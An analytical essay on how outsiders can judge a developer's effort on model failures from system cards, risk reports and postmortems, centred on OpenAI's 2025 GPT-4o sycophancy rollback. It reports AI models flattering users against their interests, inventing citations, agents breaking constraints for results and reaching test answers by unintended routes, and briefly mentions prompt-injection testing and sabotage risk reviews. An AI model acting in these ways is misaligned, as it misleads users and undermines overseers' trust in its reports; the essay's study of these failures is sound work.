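# Judging how hard AI developers worked on a model failure from their system cards, postmortems and disclosed fixes

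## What developers publish about model failures

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about how their models misbehave. The main document is the system card, which some developers call a model card. It is released with a new model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. After an incident, a developer may also publish a postmortem explaining what went wrong, why staff missed it and what will change. Researchers, journalists, customers and regulators mostly read these documents to learn how a model behaves. Some also use them to judge how seriously the developer tried to fix a recurring fault, which is harder.

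Sycophancy and hallucination are two faults of that kind. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a user plans to put all her savings into a shop with no customers, and the chatbot calls the plan bold and inspiring. Hallucination is presenting a false statement as fact. A student might ask for a source and get the author, journal and page numbers of an article that doesn't exist. Each is a failure class, a recurring kind of misbehavior that one can track from model to model.

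Newer models sometimes misbehave more than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) breaks constraints to get a result. The rate of misbehavior fell in five families and rose in four. The largest rises were 22.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok and 14.9 points for OpenAI's GPT, both larger than sampling error would explain.

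An outsider should conclude very little about the developer from a rise like that alone, or from the mere fact that a failure never goes away. Effort here means the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer spends on a class of failure, and the weight it gives that failure in release decisions.

| | Failure fixed | Failure persists |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | An easy fix, or a side effect of general progress | Neglect |
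| **High effort** | A hard problem, solved | Intractability |

Someone who watches only the model's behavior can distinguish the columns but not the rows. A failure is neglected if it persists because little effort went into fixing it, and intractable if it persists despite substantial, competent effort. The effort has to be competent because a large team that chases the wrong cause for a year learns little about how hard the problem is. A neglected failure may also be hard to fix, but nobody will know until someone tries.

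Real results also tend to be mixed. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet, while overly discouraging or moralizing replies became slightly more common. These results are useful for judging the model, but they don't show whether the improvement took three people a month or thirty people a year.

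### From training to release

Readers of these documents need a rough picture of how a chat model is made. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, describes the process unusually plainly.

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users, and at OpenAI it has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several of these scores, called reward signals, at once. They cover criteria such as whether a response is correct, helpful and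 safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it.

A thumbs-down from a user usually means something went wrong, so it is worth learning from. But users sometimes prefer agreement, and giving their approval too much weight relative to other training signals can make a model more sycophantic.

The developer then tests the candidate model. An offline evaluation runs it on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. OpenAI's offline evaluations included mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In spot checks, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it feels. Red teamers attack it to find weaknesses. Finally, in an A/B test, which is a form of online measurement, the developer gives the new version to a small number of real users and compares their ratings, preferences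 and usage with those for the old version.

In judging effort, the most telling fact about any of these tests is whether it is launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result can stop the release. Failing any other test has little consequence for the developer. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its blocking safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to launch, and it had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It promised to treat such behavior as blocking from then on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new blocking evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developer intends), which apply before the company's own staff get broad access to the model. A reader still has to check, for each test in a card, whether a bad score could have stopped the release, including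 tests of sycophancy and hallucination.

It also helps to know which version of the model a score belongs to. Anthropic tests some of the snapshots it takes during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that the public never uses.

### From two pages to two hundred

The system card grew out of the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one to two pages. Most of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. They worried that people learned of serious errors, such as face recognition that failed for darker-skinned women, only after companies had put the systems to use. A card would state who made the model and why, what data was used to test it, and how well it performed for different groups of people, and would end with ethical considerations and caveats. The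 paper included example cards for a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. The authors wanted the cards to be useful to policymakers and people affected by a model, as well as engineers.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that the "model version" entry on a card explain how the model differs from earlier versions, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. Model cards were therefore meant from the start to help readers follow a fault across versions. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. This exception is reasonable, but it covers much of what an outsider would need to estimate the work behind a fix.

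System cards extended the model card to cover the product around the model, including filters, instructions and interface. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalizing the concept, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system. Meta later published 22 system cards, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Developers have not settled on one name for these documents. Google kept "model card", Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Anthropic issued a model card for Claude 3 and a system card for Claude 3.7.

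These documents have become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to about 210 pages. About five of those pages are under the heading "Honesty and hallucinations" and some forty cover capabilities, though page counts are a poor measure of work. No heading in the contents list contains the word "sycophancy", so readers have to search the text for it. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a website of summary tables, which is closer to the original two pages.

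Longer documentation has not made coverage even across the industry. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models, using three language models to vote on whether it treated each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. Hallucination was worth four points per model, and the models together lost 124 of the 200 available. They lost more points only on deception. Automated grading is imprecise, and smaller providers account for part of the gap, since several leading developers scored around 80 percent overall while most providers fell below 60. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also scores disclosure, with outside graders awarding points for each item that a developer discloses. In both cases, a high score means that the developer wrote about the topic, but it is no evidence that anyone worked on the problem.

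### The documents around the card

Developers write all the documents in the table below themselves. The differences lie in the timing, the readers and the checking.

| Document | When it appears | Main readers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | With a new model | Customers, researchers, policymakers | Mostly the developer; outside testers run some tests |
| Addendum | With a variant or smaller update | Readers of the original card | Mostly the developer |
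| Change log of a card | When the developer revises the card | Readers of the original card | The developer |
| Release notes | With product changes | Users and programmers | The developer |
| Postmortem | After an incident | Users and the public | The developer, plus any outsiders it invites |
| Risk report | At intervals set by the developer's safety policy | The public, policymakers, outside reviewers | The developer; outside reviewers for some reports or sections |

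Some system cards are addenda to earlier cards, which makes them easy to misread. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* is a short supplement to the Claude 4 card of May 2025, which describes the test methods in detail. OpenAI's web page of system cards, *Deployment safety*, lists the document for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. A reader who finds no hallucination score in an addendum should check the parent card before concluding that nobody ran the test.

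Cards also change after publication. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log within four weeks of release. In one it corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and in another it removed a comparison chart that it thought confusing. Anthropic lowered a web-search score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after better screening caught three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. This tiny correction went against the company's own result, which is slight evidence of its good faith. Noting the date of each copy helps when tracking a failure over time. OpenAI also warns more broadly that readers should not generally treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

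Mamirov and colleagues complain that documentation is rarely updated to keep up with changes to models. The change logs partly address this, although correcting an old score is different from rerunning the test on an updated model. In May 2025, OpenAI tried to address this gap by launching a public page of safety results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, system cards covered safety only at launch, while the new page would provide ongoing updates, including hallucination rates.

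Release notes reveal the least about model failures. A typical entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* for programmers names a new model and what customers can do with it. Small updates can also alter behavior a great deal, but in 2025 OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches". In the GPT-4o postmortem, it admitted that its notes on that update had been too sparse and promised to include known limitations in future. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains dated versions of the standing instructions that its chatbot receives before each conversation. Rewriting these instructions is one of the easiest mitigations (changes meant to make a failure rarer or less harmful), and the dated versions let outsiders see some of those edits. However, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and chats with web search use others.

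A postmortem can record who decided what and on which evidence, which the other documents usually leave out. But a developer writes one when an incident has embarrassed it, so a failure that continues at a steady, tolerable rate may never prompt one.

### Risk reports and outside checks

Some developers publish risk reports under safety policies they have adopted. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company regularly assesses all its current models together and publishes the result with some redactions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early trial of such a report, came with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance, request outside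 reviews and approve the reviewers.

These reviews can be critical. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's use of a survey about its models in the February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results "provide little evidence about the level of overall risk", citing the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems. A similar review would help an outsider judge work on hallucination. But Anthropic limited the report to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", and the policy is not meant to address ordinary flattery or invented citations. The documents that get the closest outside scrutiny are therefore unlikely to discuss either failure.

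System cards do cover everyday failures, but with less outside checking. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, although outside testers contributed to its risk findings and launch decisions. For the Astra card, OpenAI worked with the testing company Gray Swan on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination test in the same card is OpenAI's own and uses ChatGPT conversations that outsiders do not have.

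Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still depend on public information, from which a reader can rarely tell whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". They are campaigning for independent auditors with access to company records, which gives them an interest in the claim, but it is hard to dispute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 more candid than he had expected, with alarming details that the company had no obligation to reveal. He thought somewhat better of Anthropic for it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which even a sympathetic reader like him could not check from the report alone.

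## What counts as effort, and how much a disclosure can prove

Effort includes inputs (staff, computing power, money and time), activities (such as measuring the failure, training the model against it or inviting outsiders to test for it) and the weight the failure gets in release decisions. An outsider can see some of these much more easily than others. Test scores are outcomes, but readers easily mistake them for effort because they are often the only figures in the document.

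Inputs are hard to assign to one failure because the same training often addresses several. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied AI agents that invent and test fixes for misbehaving models. In one experiment, an agent worked on ten failures together because a fix for one can make another worse. It would be hard to say how much of that work went into any one of them, such as sycophancy. Staff hours are also becoming a poorer measure of work. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. A developer that uses agents could test hundreds of fixes with little staff time, so it also helps to know how many different fixes it tried.

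Giving weight to a failure in release decisions may take no staff time. Flattery can earn a chatbot higher ratings, so a developer that releases a franker version anyway has given up some product appeal to reduce sycophancy. That is better evidence that a developer takes the problem seriously than a large research team whose findings never delay a release.

### Why scores are weak evidence of effort

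Economists know this problem from employment, where an employer often sees the result but not the work. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a worker whose results depend on both hidden effort and chance. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. The machine may still break within a week even if he was careful, so a breakdown is only imperfect evidence of how hard he worked. Holmstrom also showed that, in his model, any additional information about the worker's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. Disclosures are therefore worth reading closely even when none of them proves how hard a developer worked.

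The larger complication with AI models is that general progress can also raise safety scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 chat models by general capability, using a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared that ranking with the models' results on safety tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2 percent, where 100 percent would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate about as closely. A developer that trained a more capable model and did nothing specific about falsehoods could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

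The choice of metric can have the same effect. Calibration, which matters for hallucination, means that a model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, and the other measure had a 20.1 percent correlation. A company that reports a better Brier score for its newer model is therefore mostly reporting that the model knows more.

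For sycophancy the correlation was −66.8 percent, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The models tested, such as Llama 3, were from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since. A correlation across different companies' models also can't establish that capability caused the sycophancy. Still, a developer that kept its sycophancy score level while making its models more capable may have worked quite hard to do so.

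Targeted work can improve scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. But a better score doesn't show how much work was needed, and sometimes very little is.

The study by Chen and colleagues is a rare case in which both the effort and the outcome are public. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every fix had to train the model in about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip. Each agent cost $4 an hour to run, so the total was less than $1,000 per failure, excluding the chips. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, which two of its researchers co-wrote, the best fixes closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures,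 they also improved results on a held-out test that the agents never saw.

The models were small, and the definitions were narrow. Hallucination, for example, meant making claims that a supplied source did not support. The headline scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Even so, a large improvement on a public benchmark can clearly take little effort.

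Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent using a weaker model raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Production training presumably has to address far more than the ten failures in the audit, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic wasted its effort. But an outsider who saw only the two scores couldn't tell how different the work behind them was.

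Developers may not know which of their changes reduced a failure. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that a fault it calls "biased reasoning" had become less common from one production model to the next. It hypothesized, with some supporting evidence, that changes to its training were responsible. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Since the company has all the records and can still only hypothesize about the cause, a reader who has only two scores should be very cautious about inferring one.

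### A scale of evidence

Some disclosures are still much better evidence than others. To compare them, it helps to ask how much work a developer would have to do before it could truthfully publish the same thing. The table orders disclosures from least to most work, and assumes that the developer is telling the truth.

| What the developer discloses | What it rules out | What could still be true |
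|---|---|---|
| A bare mention of the failure | Ignorance of the problem | Nobody is working on it |
| A published number | Nobody measured it | Someone ran an existing test once |
| The same test on several models | A single measurement for show | The developer watches the failure but doesn't try to fix it |
| Training aimed at the failure | Watching without acting | The training was small, or improved only the test score |
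| A test that can block a launch | No formal weight in release decisions | The pass mark is so lenient that every model passes |
| Stated staff, computing power, money or time | Trivial effort, if the amounts are large | The amounts cover other work, or went into a poor approach |

A published test result is weaker evidence than it looks, because other researchers usually lack the information to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, test and metric. Of these groups, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and test. The outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

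Most numbers also come from a single source. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of model and test combinations. When several organizations published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases, although some of those gaps may be sampling noise. Safety benchmarks relied less than most on the developer as the only source, but those benchmarks are public, and outsiders can't rerun a company's private test of sycophancy.

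Repeating a test is more informative, provided the questions and grading stay the same. It shows that the developer routinely checks for the failure. But a company can run the same hallucination test on five models in a row without ever assigning anyone to improve the result.

A company's bare statement that it "trained the model to be less sycophantic" is weaker evidence of effort in 2026 than it would have been a few years earlier, because training aimed at one failure now implies less skilled labor. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) with minimal human intervention. The statement is much stronger evidence if the developer also explains what data it used, which other approaches failed and whether the gain carried over to a held-out test. The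 held-out test matters because Chen and colleagues found that agents working against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized.

A launch-blocking test is the first item in the table that concerns how much a failure affects release decisions, so it doesn't fit perfectly into a single ranking. A small company with one part-time tester might block a launch over sycophancy, while a large one might spend millions on research that has no influence on releases. The best evidence that such a test matters is a case where a company delayed a release because the model failed it.

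The resources a developer says it used come closest to showing its effort, but they are still only claims. The auditing scheme of Brundage and colleagues gives an idea of what checking them would involve. At the lowest of its four levels, auditors receive written representations from the company and assurances about how it trained the model. Only from the second level do they see records of how the company allocated its computing power, what it decided and which concerns staff escalated. Even at that level, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

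### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a disclosure should change a reader's estimate of how hard a developer worked. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader begins with no idea whether a developer has worked hard on sycophancy, and gives high effort a probability of 0.5. A developer that made a high effort has a 0.6 chance of publishing a detailed account of it. One that made a low effort has a 0.15 chance of publishing something equally detailed. If the account appears, the probability of high effort becomes

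0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.8.

A developer that worked hard has a 0.4 chance of publishing no account, and one that didn't has a 0.85 chance. If no account appears, the probability that the developer worked hard falls to 0.32. Silence counts against the developer here, but not decisively, since it has many possible causes besides neglect.

Suppose the failure persists in the next model. Under high effort, the chance of this is 0.2 if the problem is tractable and 0.8 if it is hard. Under low effort, the chances are 0.85 and 0.95, because a failure that nobody works on will probably persist either way. After the detailed account, a tractable problem persists with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.33, and a hard one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.83. The ratio of the second probability to the first measures how strongly persistence favors "hard".

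| What the reader knows | Probability of high effort | Persists if tractable | Persists if hard | Ratio in favor of "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort was certainly high | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Detailed disclosure | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Silence | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Effort was certainly low | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.1 to 1 |

A reader who started with even odds that the problem was hard would put the chance at about 72 percent after the disclosure and 58 percent after silence, neither of which is close to proof. Even a reader who was certain the developer had made a serious effort would only reach 80 percent, because good teams sometimes fail at tractable problems.

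A failure's persistence also lowers the estimate of effort. If hard and tractable problems are equally common, learning that the failure is still there lowers the probability of high effort from 0.8 to 0.69 when the developer has given a detailed account, and from 0.32 to 0.21 when it has said nothing. Treating a persistent failure as a sign of neglect is therefore not unreasonable, but in this example a detailed account outweighs that sign.

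The result depends heavily on the 0.15 probability that a developer that had done little could produce an equally impressive account. If that probability were 0.4, the disclosure would raise the probability of high effort only to 0.6, and persistence would favor "hard" by 1.9 to 1. This is why the disclosures at the top of the earlier table, which take little work to produce, barely change the answer.

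### Where the example can mislead

The example assumes that developers put the same effort into hard and tractable problems, but they may form an impression of the difficulty first. Suppose a developer prefers work that will succeed, so it makes a high effort on 70 percent of tractable failures but only 30 percent of hard ones. Disclosure and silence are then also clues to difficulty. A detailed account followed by persistence now favors "hard" by 2.0 to 1, and silence followed by persistence favors it by 2.4 to 1. This reverses the earlier order, making silence the stronger evidence of a hard problem, because the failures that the developer avoids are more often hard.

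This shouldn't reassure anyone, because the evidence that the failure is hard would be mostly the developer's untested first impression. If the developer has the opposite habit, making a high effort on 70 percent of hard failures and 30 percent of tractable ones, the ratio after a detailed account rises to 3.0 to 1. If the developer said nothing and the failure persisted, that would then slightly favor "tractable". Outsiders seldom know which habit a developer has.

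A system card, a blog post and an interview by the same company are usually not independent evidence, because they draw on the same staff, the same test and the same decision about what to publish. If one detailed account multiplies the odds of high effort by four, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A second, independent account of the same strength would raise it to 0.94. If the second account is a blog post that merely repeats the system card, the probability should stay at 0.8. An outside test or an account by a former employee would add more than the blog post, even if it were shorter.

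The most serious difficulty is that developers can work hard on the wrong idea. Suppose half of all high-effort projects do so, and therefore do no better than low-effort ones. A failure's persistence after a detailed disclosure then favors "hard" by only 1.5 to 1, instead of 2.5 to 1.

### Learning from failed attempts

Some published theory covers how to infer a problem's difficulty from unsuccessful work on it. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats difficulty as the amount of resources that would solve the problem completely, so failing after using a given amount shows that the difficulty is greater than that. For problems whose rough scale is unknown, he suggests assuming that each doubling of resources is equally likely to bring a solution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a later essay, supports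 this by observing that a roughly constant share of open mathematical conjectures is proved each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

Suppose a fix might need anything from 1 to 1,000 staff-months, with a one in three chance that it needs more than 100. After two staff-months without success, that chance rises to 37 percent. After ten it is 50 percent, and after 100 it is certain. So the inference depends heavily on how much work the developer has done, and a reader who knows only that the failure persists doesn't know that. This calculation also treats a problem as either solved or not, which fits sycophancy poorly because a developer can halve the failure and see it return in the next model.

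Cotton-Barratt's model treats resources as interchangeable, a simplification he acknowledges. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) gives a more realistic account. In Wu's model, a problem is easy or hard, and the solver has to think up approaches, each either valid or flawed. Work on a valid approach eventually succeeds, sooner if the problem is easy, but work on a flawed one never does. When nothing has worked, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. The best strategy is then to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones that looked like failures.

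A list of what a developer tried and abandoned can be better evidence than a budget that a problem is hard. As an invented example, suppose half of all approaches are valid, and a valid one succeeds after one month on average if the problem is easy and after ten months if it is hard. A team that spends 30 months on one approach without success has learned almost nothing about the difficulty. The evidence favors "hard" by only 1.05 to 1, because by then the approach is almost certainly flawed. If the team had spent the same 30 months on ten approaches, three months each, and all had failed, the evidence would favor "hard" by about 157 to 1.

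Wu also finds that people who need an investor's support tend to stay with each approach for too long and try too few new ones. His model concerns entrepreneurs, but something similar could happen inside an AI company. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment also tried little variety. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used the same basic technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Their scores kept improving anyway, and across the ten failures a wider range of ideas was not associated with better results. Persisting with one good idea can work well for fixing a problem, but if it fails, that is little evidence about whether another idea would have succeeded.

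Chen and colleagues asked 28 volunteers, all experienced safety researchers, to spend up to eight hours each on a fix, without a chance to revise it after seeing results. On three of the seven failures the volunteers worked on, no human proposal improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities. On deception, the human proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents, with many attempts and constant feedback, averaged 85 percent. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is unfair to the humans. But anyone who had seen only the results from these qualified people, who had made an honest attempt, might well have wrongly concluded that the failures were hard to fix.

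## Reading a postmortem: the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

OpenAI published two postmortems, three days apart, about its overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times that November, gives another account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Readers can therefore check the company's version against an outside one, which is rarely possible.

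### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* listed better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. By Saturday he had also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

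OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, April 29, Altman wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported. OpenAI published a short explanation late that night, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). It published a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

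The quick rollback is weak evidence that OpenAI worked hard on sycophancy. OpenAI reversed a release to some 500 million weekly users in about a day, but it only had to restore a model it already had. That model may have had the same fault. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman complaining that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, so the problem apparently started before April 24.

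### OpenAI's explanation

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives only one explanation, which is that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The post doesn't mention pre-launch tests, testers or the decision to launch. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second post, which he likened to a good postmortem of a service outage.

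In the long post, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. Engineers had found ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

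Changes that look harmless separately can add up, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a user-approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has all the weight, training favors the frank reply. Three changes then each move 15 percent of the total weight to user approval. The frank reply still leads by 0.59 to 0.48 after one change and by 0.57 to 0.55 after two, but after the third the flattering reply leads by 0.63 to 0.56. An engineer who tested each change separately would never see the flattering reply score higher, so someone has to test the combined model specifically for flattery.

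OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. It could, for example, have retrained the model without the new signal and compared the two versions' sycophancy. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, after collecting ratings for a couple of years, seemed to be training on them this way for the first time. But OpenAI's first post described teaching models with such ratings as its normal practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of comparisons between slightly different answers. If so, the company relied on user approval for much more than one added signal.

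### What OpenAI did before the launch

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related issues such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. This work was substantial, but it concerned users' emotional well-being rather than flattery.

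Very little of this work influenced releases. The research on emotional reliance had not become part of the deployment process, and OpenAI still had no sycophancy test. Even with one, a bad score might not have stopped the launch, since the hallucination tests mostly didn't block launches.

Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns alone, but launched it because of the users' response.

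The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because it could not show whether users liked the new version for being more helpful or for flattering them more. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then judged it partly by user approval, so the same bias could affect both training and evaluation.

All this is good evidence of neglect at the release stage. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it. A test was clearly feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's account is fairly credible here because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing admissions. It also conceded that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus".

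OpenAI's decision to launch is easier to defend than its failure to test for sycophancy. The testers' doubts, at least as OpenAI describes them, were vague, and many product teams would probably have launched with such favorable numbers. But the numbers were favorable partly because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not neglected the problem entirely, since it was doing related research and its primary reward signal had apparently restrained the behavior before.

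The episode provides little evidence about whether sycophancy is intractable, because OpenAI hadn't tried and failed to get the update past a sycophancy test. The company undid April's increase by withdrawing the whole update, so the rollback didn't show whether engineers could remove the flattery and keep the update's other improvements.

Some later evidence suggests the problem was hard to fix. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. But these reports are second-hand, cover a single model, and concern harm to vulnerable users, which is a broader problem than flattery. OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man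 era may finally be coming to an end*. If that is right, the company could do much better than it did in April 2025.

### The New York Times account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree with OpenAI on the outline. Engineers created many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check and thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it anyway.

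The accounts differ most on how specific the warning was. OpenAI describes a general unease about tone, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. They don't date the channel, but their narrative places it before the launch decision. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy there without recording it as a formal test finding. But if the Times's sequence is right, OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis rather than a vague feeling, which strengthens the case for neglect.

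The Times investigation also dates the first warnings earlier, to March. Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails that month from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that the emails put the new behavior "on our radar", but neither of OpenAI's posts mentions them.

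OpenAI also said in its first post that it had returned users to a version "with more balanced behavior", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known as GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If this report is right, OpenAI made a second release decision that gave capability more weight than sycophancy, this time after the public complaints.

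The two accounts rest on different evidence. OpenAI could consult its own test results, training records and messages, but it chose what to publish, and nobody outside the company checked its account. The reporters relied on interviews with people who spoke either with the company's approval or anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Four employees supported the claim about daily returns and three supported the claim about the Slack channel, but the reporters cite only one member of Model Behavior for the team's view that HH felt off. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke on the record about the scramble after the launch.

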